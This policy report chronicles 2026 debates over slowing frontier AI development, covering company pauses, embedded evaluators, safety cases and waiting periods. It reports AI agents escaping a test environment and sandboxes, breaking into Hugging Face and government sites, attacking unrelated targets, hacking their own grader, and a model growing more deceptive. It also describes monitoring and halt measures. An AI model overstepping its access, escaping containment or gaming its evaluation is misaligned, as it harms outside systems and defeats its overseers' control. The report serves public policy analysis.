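The US government was less consistent. In June President Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether to submit new models for review. But *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in the same month the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export-control law, since it had no AI safety law to apply.

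### July: a request for the tools to slow down

In late July, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated research might advance AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

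The statement eventually had 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei, Ilya Sutskever, Google DeepMind's Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to Notebookcheck, the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI organized it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies after it came out. The signatories asked for preparation, but they did not promise to slow down or ask anyone to do so yet.

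The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed the immediate criticisms. Some people suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. Others thought the signatories were naive about China, or asked why an industry needed the US government's help to stop its own work.

The usual answer to that last question is that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios put it in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Suppose each of two companies scores 4 points a month if it races while the other goes slowly, 3 if both go slowly, 2 if both race, and 1 if it goes slowly alone. Whatever one company does, the other scores more by racing. Both therefore race, and each gets 2 points instead of the 3 it would get if both went slowly.

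Inspections can make cheating a losing strategy. Suppose an agreement is meant to last *T* months, inspectors catch a cheat after *d* months, and both companies race for the remaining time. The cheat scores 4*d* + 2(*T* − *d*) in total, while each company would score 3*T* if both kept the agreement. Cheating loses if *T* is more than twice *d*, so a one-year slowdown would need inspectors who catch cheats in under six months. But if a few months of secret research could produce a permanent lead, the cheat would keep scoring 4 points a month after being caught, and inspectors would have to be much faster.

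John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement but added that he wanted companies to start designing such arrangements before the government got involved.

### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pause

OpenAI had disclosed earlier in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Amodei later described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task without being told to, and some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. They also tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

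Other companies had similar but less serious incidents. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had got into real computer systems, and that both companies paused some of their testing. Meta then disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

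On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This is the level at which its safety framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave details of what the company had stopped:

- Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then let this work resume piece by piece.
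- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller ones.

OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools. The new monitoring system was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff could not show within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

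Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though in its own post it listed the incident first among its reasons for them. Fortune noted that OpenAI's framework had already committed it to pausing at the Critical level. The pause therefore shows that a promise tied to a danger threshold can affect what a company does, even after companies had weakened such promises for several years.

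The pause was also brief and partial. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than a month later, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

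### Pachocki, Coxon and Hubinger

Jakub Pachocki published his essay on 6 September, the same day that OpenAI released figures on how much of its research AI was doing. He believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place. He wanted company safety frameworks to become widely required conditions for continuing development, enforceable by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

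OpenAI was still directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because Pachocki thought this was the only way to stay at the frontier. He said he was not recommending a great acceleration as the best choice for the whole field. This was the prisoner's dilemma again. He proposed both coordinating a slowdown and steering automated research towards safety, but the phrase "much longer" did not set a date by which OpenAI had to do either.

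Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a post on X. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but had persuaded themselves that they had to reach superintelligence first. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake.

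Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time people who still worked at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

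Hubinger's estimate of the danger is a personal judgment, but he was in a good position to know whether Anthropic had a plan. His statement fits Sam Bowman's 2024 checklist, which left the core problems of alignment for AI researchers to solve later. In 2023 Anthropic said it would act as though alignment might be impossible until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. By Hubinger's account, Anthropic was still building stronger models without that evidence.

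### Amodei's two reasons

On 12 September Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He said that if this went unchecked, people could become unable to understand or control the results. METR's October estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic supported his claim that progress had sped up.

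His second reason was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The forecast is unusually easy to check because its window runs from March to September 2027.

The argument for slower progress depends on alignment failing to improve as capabilities do. Pachocki had reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is some evidence that alignment can keep improving. But later in September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor, so developers could not count on each model being better aligned than the last.

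Amodei proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators in every frontier company, coordinating among companies in democracies, and seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic to the first. Under his plan, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

### Why 2026 and not 2023?

Amodei still thought that the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to be worth studying. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", because researchers can now study the failures that matter. He thought that if a slowdown gave researchers an extra year or two before models reached critical levels, they could greatly reduce the danger.

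The argument counts against a single pause in 2023. Suppose models useful for studying deception first appeared in early 2026 and dangerous ones would appear in early 2027. A six-month pause in 2023 would have delayed both by six months, so researchers would still have had only a year between them. A six-month pause in 2026 would extend that gap to 18 months.

This argument works less well against slower progress in general. If the field had advanced at half speed from 2023 onwards, the same researchers would have had two years between the useful models and the dangerous ones. Governments could also have used the time to work out how to inspect data centres and enforce an agreement, which did not require better models. In its June report, Anthropic noted that earlier arms-control systems had taken decades to build and wrote, "We don't have that long."

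Amodei's argument also doesn't establish when to slow down. Researchers will probably learn more from the models of 2027 than from those of 2026, so a developer could use the same reasoning to justify waiting another year. Amodei has to argue that waiting would now be too dangerous, so his case depends more on his forecast about the botnet than on his comparison with 2023.

### What the other chief executives said

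*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the responses to Amodei's essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later, Elon Musk, who had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised access for outside evaluators. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed towards "the right path forward", though the details needed working through. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also indicated agreement. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the risks as overblown.

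None of these short social media posts specified how much slower progress should be, and only Altman's promise about evaluators gave outsiders something to check. Musk also had a commercial interest in good relations with Amodei, since Anthropic rents much of its computing power from him (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

### New evidence or other motives?

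The simplest explanation is that developers changed their minds because of what they had learned, and the order of events fits this well. Anthropic measured how much its research was speeding up, several companies' models attacked real systems, and Astra reached a danger level that no earlier OpenAI model had. But developers also gained other reasons to speak up during these months.

One explanation is the prospect of harsh regulation. Members of Congress had been working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill since August, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. That could explain why so many chief executives agreed on the same day, four days after Coxon's post. It doesn't explain why, in June, when Congress was under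 much less pressure, Amodei asked for a law that could block his own company's models.

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, thought regulatory capture explained the developers' requests for slower progress. Large companies can afford tests that would ruin a small competitor. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Palihapitiya's complaint has some basis, because Amodei's proposed threshold of computing power would exempt most small developers but not a well-funded company that publishes its models' weights.

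Money could have influenced the companies in either direction. Nolan reported that Anthropic hoped to sell shares to the public as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Saying that a product might take over the internet advertises its power, but a promise to develop it more slowly should worry investors. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that some of Anthropic's investors had wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings. Both companies would also have to disclose serious risks to buyers of their shares, so their lawyers had a reason to welcome frankness.

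Altman announced on the day of Amodei's essay that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. Nolan had reported three days earlier that OpenAI's plans were already slipping towards 2027, so the decision may have been less of a sacrifice than it looks. Coxon's case is clearer, because he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares, and so had nothing to gain from raising their value.

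The last suspected motive was the congressional elections on 3 November. Trump called the warnings "a hoax", and Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Musk called Coxon's post a psy-op, meaning a covert attempt to manipulate opinion (Siegel, 2026, *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation*). The elections did make lawmakers more attentive, but OpenAI brought in its first embedded evaluators two weeks after the vote, which it would have had little reason to do if the campaign had been about the elections.

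New evidence therefore best explains the change that began in June, while political pressure probably explains much of the sudden agreement in September. Sacks wrote that the companies faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He meant that their motives were selfish, but his claim is also a reason to take the warnings seriously, because a company that fears being sued for a disaster must think the disaster could happen.

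### The objection about China

Sacks opposed a coordinated slowdown. He told the companies that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". In August he also argued that an agency for testing AI would create long queues and "handicap the U.S. relative to China", which would not accept the same rules. Fortune (2026) called this a false choice between no regulation and ruinous regulation, and repeated the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a sandwich shop in San Francisco has to follow more rules than OpenAI or Anthropic.

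On the first point, Anthropic had already argued in June that a company slowing down alone would only give up its place. But Sacks's challenge is harder to answer when applied to the leading companies as a group. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all wanted to slow down, as their leaders said, they could each have announced a slower schedule that weekend. Amodei replied that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

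Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more concerned about losing to China. On 8 September he said that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter" (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Sacks had made a similar argument in July, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong new model, Kimi K3.

Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies were ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them and create a serious national security risk. He wanted an extra year or two, but by OpenAI's account the best open-weight models were only a few months behind in cyber abilities. If the lead is that short overall, democracies can't slow down for as long as he wants unless they lengthen it or persuade the Chinese government to slow down too. Anthropic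 again asked for a ban on selling advanced chips to China, partly to lengthen the lead.

On 3 October Bessent said that "alarmism" without solutions was not leadership and that AI companies had to take responsibility for their own risks (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). The charge was unfair to Amodei, who had proposed a testing law in June and three steps in September. Bessent also conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable (International Business Times, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*), and he said the United States would propose a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents.

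By November the two governments had set up a dialogue on what Bessent called "super intelligence". ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes a channel for reporting serious incidents and comparing ways to test models before release. Neither government had committed to slowing down.

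## September to December 2026: what the plans for slower progress require

Amodei wrote that the slowdown the other chief executives endorsed in September does not mean halting model training or technical progress. He named no target rate of progress, so how much the plan would slow development depended on rules that companies and governments still had to write. By the start of December, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proposed some rules and delayed some of their own work.

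### Amodei's three steps

| Step | Who must act | What they would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier company | Give outside assessors lasting access, much like an employee's | Anthropic has committed itself and begun; OpenAI is running a pilot |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies, with their governments' support | Agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress | Several proposals, no agreed limit |
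| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Seek agreement where possible and check that everyone complies | The US and China are talking and have a channel for reporting incidents |

The only measure Anthropic committed itself to was embedded evaluators, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Evaluators do not slow progress by themselves. But if a company agrees to limit how it uses its newest model inside its own data centres, its rivals need someone there who can tell them whether it is complying.

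The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help judge whether its models are aligned. Amodei wants them to examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. An evaluator who watched the training might notice that the company had trained a model on material very similar to the test, or had skipped a safeguard to meet a deadline.

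Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's staff. Those supervisors work for the state and are backed by its legal powers. METR, his example of an evaluator, works inside a company only because the company lets it. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed that an evaluator may see a great deal and still be unable to tell anyone outside the company. A company that dislikes an evaluator's findings may also decline to invite it back. OpenAI's pilot with METR and three other organizations has the same weakness.

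Agreement among companies in democracies is harder to arrange, partly because competition law is meant in part to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back better products. A deal between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to delay their next models would look a lot like that. They can probably share a safety test without legal trouble, but they would want a government's permission before agreeing on how fast to develop new models.

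Coordination with authoritarian governments is the vaguest part of the plan. In September, Amodei wanted democracies to attempt it "to the extent this is possible". In November, he named China and added that the United States should maintain its export controls at the same time, which would rule out offering China chips in exchange for its cooperation.

### The White House accord and the hotline

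The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September, the day AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Greg Brockman was due to attend for OpenAI. Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

This gave the idea official support, which matters to a company that fears being the only one to let outsiders in. But the government can't fine a company for ignoring an accord unless Congress has passed a law allowing it. Two months later, Amodei was asking for a law requiring every frontier company to admit evaluators, so he evidently did not think the accord was enough.

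Amodei also praised the White House for steps to establish an incident reporting hotline with China. Two governments can use a hotline without trusting each other much. If agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, the U.S. government could quickly tell Beijing that it was an accident, before China planned a response. A record of honest calls might also make each government more willing to believe the other about something harder to check, such as the size of a training run.

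A hotline conveys only incidents that a government knows about and chooses to report, and it does not limit the AI models either country trains.

### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, eight days after Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development. The company had found that some of its agents were exceeding their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without authorization. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an agent had also escaped from its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which OpenAI was training it. The pause was the company's second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

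OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Beaumont reported. It resumed on 1 October, after eleven days. The condition was reasonable, but OpenAI alone decided when it was met.

Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", which is plausible because the leading companies are only months apart. The pause was very short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the danger.

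OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the company's new precautions between research, use by its own staff, and public release. Models in training are no longer connected to the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet anyway, and that research jobs stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

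The 35 seconds begin when the order is given. In August, OpenAI had aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and a capable agent can do a lot in that time. Cutting the connection beforehand is probably the more valuable change, because it helps even when nobody has noticed a problem.

### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the pause ended, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complications nobody has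 seen before.

A Chinese news report by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the procedure in detail:

1. The training team writes an argument that covers how it aligns the model, how it contains it, and how it monitors it during training.
2. A colleague from outside that group of authors writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
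3. Senior leaders review both documents. They include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts its plan for pausing every run affected.
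5. After a serious incident, OpenAI investigates the cause, tells affected outsiders as soon as possible, and publishes its findings.

Under the guidelines, OpenAI would also keep records of its agents' actions that nobody can alter afterwards, and check whether models were adjusting their behaviour because they recognized a test. It would hold the senior leader of each run responsible for the safety case and consider this when assessing that person's performance.

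This procedure is much more specific than a promise to be careful. The individual veto is especially good because one worried person can stop a run without persuading the others. The dissent report makes it someone's job to disagree, which is easier than volunteering to.

But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and most of them probably want the next model to succeed. Aviation has faced a similar conflict of interest. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. OpenAI's guidelines would give auditors enough access to check whether the argument holds up, but no veto. When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was still putting them into practice and expected to revise them.

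### Five principles for a law

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei turned his plan for coordination among democracies into an outline for American legislation. He presented five principles as the least that an effective law should contain:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks from alignment, monitoring and security each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also disclose serious incidents publicly.
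2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test frontier models, and companies could not opt out.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give evaluators roughly an employee's access, so that they could judge whether its precautions were adequate and worked as described.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones.
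5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law would block companies from training or deploying models that reached certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", in words quoted by Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Amodei's June proposal would have let the government block a model's release. He now wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well, a power that could have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test. He also wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. Anthropic had its own reason to want such a process, because the White House had briefly banned two of the company's models in June.

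In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgments while the science of assessing AI risk is so immature. He still supports the power to block models. He sees many problems with it but thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

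Two other parts of the outline weaken the charge that Anthropic wants regulation for its own advantage. Amodei opposes using a federal law to stop states from going further in most areas, and he says a company should not escape liability for harm just because it complied with the rules, as Mowshowitz reports with approval. An established company that mainly wanted protection would usually ask for the opposite on both points. The charge could still be partly right, because the testing requirements could be hard on a smaller competitor.

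### How a waiting period works

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a range of activities. At the mild end, AI models already write code for filtering training data and make calculations on chips more efficient. At the extreme end, a model would build its successor, which would build another, without people taking part or understanding the process. He calls this "full RSI" and thinks any company's attempt at it would be dangerous.

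Amodei would draw a line between these extremes with a waiting period. After finishing a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer could not use it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models for a set time. He suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified agency increase this substantially.

People would then have time to find a model's flaws before it helped to shape the next one. The restriction applies only to capabilities work, so the developer could use its new model for alignment research from the first day. That would help with a weakness in the plan to automate alignment research, which is that the same tools speed up everything else.

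Enforcing this distinction would be difficult because alignment and capabilities research share so much daily work. If an engineer asks the new model to speed up training software, the change helps safety and capabilities experiments equally, and evaluators would have to decide whether to count such requests. The word "significantly" is also a problem, since a company could improve its models in many small steps and argue that no single one was large enough to start the clock.

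Anthropic is testing a shorter version on itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and a "first small step" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing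 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

These steps go further than Anthropic's safety policy requires. The company took them alone, although it had argued in June that a pause by one company would achieve little.

Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and its share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news (Parekh 2026, *AI*). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives little support to the claim that Anthropic could not have afforded a longer delay.

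### How much time these measures would buy

The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate the effects. Lifland gives these median delays:

| Measure | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months later | about 3.5 to 5 months later |
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |

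Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only an estimated two or three days. Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low.

The estimates rest on generous assumptions. They assume that the longer waiting period begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, which is stricter than Amodei's proposal. The 14-day figures also assume that the wait stays in force while AI takes over its own development, but Anthropic has promised only a trial. All the figures are midpoints of wide ranges, so the true delays could be much longer or shorter.

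A 60-day wait after every new model adds up to a delay of only about two months, because developers continue their research during each wait. They use their previous model, which is slower than the new one but still quite useful.

A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose that each new model takes 120 units of research to build. With its present AI, a company does one unit a day, and each new model doubles its speed. The table gives the day on which each model is ready:

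| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 180 | 187 | 210 |
| 3 | 210 | 224 | 270 |
| 4 | 225 | 246 | 300 |

Under the 14-day rule, the company works for two weeks after each model at half the speed it could have reached, which delays it by seven days. This happens three times before model 4 is ready, so the company finishes 21 days late. Under the 60-day rule, the three waits total 180 days, but the company finishes only 75 days late.

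The AI Futures Project's model is much more detailed than this example and uses different numbers. But the example also suggests why Lifland estimates a longer delay for the later milestone. More new models arrive before it, and each one adds another wait.

Postponing a single training run does even less to slow progress, because Anthropic's researchers keep working. They can spend the six weeks improving their methods, which will benefit the run that starts in January. The company does lose the new model's help with research during those weeks. If that help would have made research 6% faster, the company would need 42 days to make the progress it could have made in about 39.6 days (42/1.06), a loss of about 2.4 days.

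The training delay could still be worthwhile. Its stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and protecting the model's weights from theft is useful whenever the model arrives. The delay should be judged by whether security and alignment improve, which Anthropic's embedded evaluators are well placed to find out.

The 14-day wait is harder to defend as a way of gaining time. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, supposes that AI will reach a critical level of capability after six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because research would continue throughout. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and writes that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when the driver needs to stop.

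Lifland is less critical of the 14-day wait. He calls it "non-negligible" and thinks it useful for a company to practise the technique. A trial could show, for example, how often staff ask for exceptions and whether evaluators can tell when someone has broken the rule. This would help whoever had to enforce a 90-day wait.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, "People must remain in control of the future". They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier company should be willing to say the same.

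They proposed setting "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and requiring developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before going beyond each capability threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. OpenAI still considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

OpenAI's leaders suggested a yearly limit on capability growth in 2023. The new proposal instead limits how far AI can get ahead of people, so it would allow fast progress up to that limit and none beyond it until safeguards caught up. It also comes closer to describing an end state, in which people stay in control because AI never gets further ahead of them than society has decided to allow.

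To measure that distance, Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calls it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Jakub Pachocki had proposed it as a shared measure the week before, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. The usual formula is:

perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

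Each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that came next in the text, and *n* is the number of predictions. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to one in four lowers its perplexity to 4.

Perplexity has advantages as a shared measure. It takes little compute to calculate, it changes smoothly as models improve, and a developer can measure it before training the model to act as an agent. An inspector could therefore get an early indication of what a model might become.

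Perplexity also has serious weaknesses. The score depends on which text the inspector uses and how the model divides it into pieces, so companies would have to standardize both. A model that saw the test text during training would score misleadingly well. Reinforcement learning or better tools can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. It is also unclear how perplexity would show how far AI is ahead of people, because language models were already better than people at guessing the next word years ago, when they could do very few of the jobs people do.

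Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, so it does not rely on this score. That is a sensible place to start, and given Pachocki's warnings about monitoring, the threshold may be close.

Constantin points out that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, dismissed OpenAI's two rules as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He goes too far, because a rule that ties progress to monitoring could bind a company quite soon. But without a numerical limit and an inspector, nobody could show that OpenAI had broken the rule.

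### Does the plan need a deal with China first?

Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Lifland notes that Amodei rarely mentions international coordination in the November essay, and infers that Amodei thinks a slowdown within the United States could be enough. Lifland disagrees because he thinks it would take many years of slower progress to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

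The disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is. If researchers need one more year and the United States is a year ahead, American companies could use that lead to finish the work without China's agreement. If researchers need ten years, the lead would run out, and the companies would have to finish the work while racing China or persuade China to slow down as well. Amodei has not published the reasoning behind his more hopeful estimate in enough detail for outsiders to check it. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts the estimate more than he argues for it.

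Lifland proposes a different order. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it was serious, and would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if that failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing, while the US government looked for ways to slow China down.

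Amodei replies that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the technology has great benefits. He argues that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes him, agrees with him about this.

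A pause would be risky because, as Amodei argues, China might use the time to catch up and then refuse to negotiate. But his own plan also has a drawback, since a Chinese official could reasonably see 14-day waits and tighter chip controls as an attempt to stay ahead rather than as evidence of alarm. A government would show its alarm much more clearly by stopping its own companies.

A deal limited to the United States and China, or to a coalition of democracies, would also leave out most of the countries that AI-assisted attacks could harm. Many of them have no frontier AI company and little defence against a new pathogen. They may be more willing to accept inspections and report incidents under rules they helped to write. Altman moved in this direction in September, when he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

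### Counting chips or judging arguments

Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about what a pacing law should limit. Amodei's fifth principle would let a developer continue past a threshold if its safeguards had kept up, which someone would have to judge. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power companies use for AI research and development, and his group has argued that pacing by safety case is not the right approach for now.

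Caps are easier to check than safety cases, because an inspector can count chips and examine records of how a company used them without settling whether a model is aligned. To check a safety case, an inspector has to evaluate a long technical argument written by a company with a lot of money at stake. If AI agents helped to write the argument, it might also contain the hidden errors that Bowkis and colleagues warned about.

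However, like the threshold in OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an inspectorate, a fixed cap would become looser as research methods improved. Officials would have to keep lowering it, and companies would dispute each reduction. A cap would also slow alignment research unless the law exempted it. Inspectors would then have to tell alignment research apart from other research, which would also be a problem with a waiting period.

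A cap also gives governments no way to tell when it is safe to speed up again. Amodei's rule at least ties the restriction to the danger, so a developer that solved its safety problems could continue. A law could combine the two by limiting speed with a cap and using safety cases to decide when to raise it. Governments could then start with the cap, which they can check now, while researchers work on making safety cases reliable enough to use.

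### Should companies set their own pace?

In a policy paper from June, OpenAI wrote that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". It wanted them made through democratic processes instead. Many critics would agree, and would add that the companies have been making these decisions all along. Landymore found it almost satirical that the head of one of the largest AI companies was worried about the speed of AI when he was in a position to act on it.

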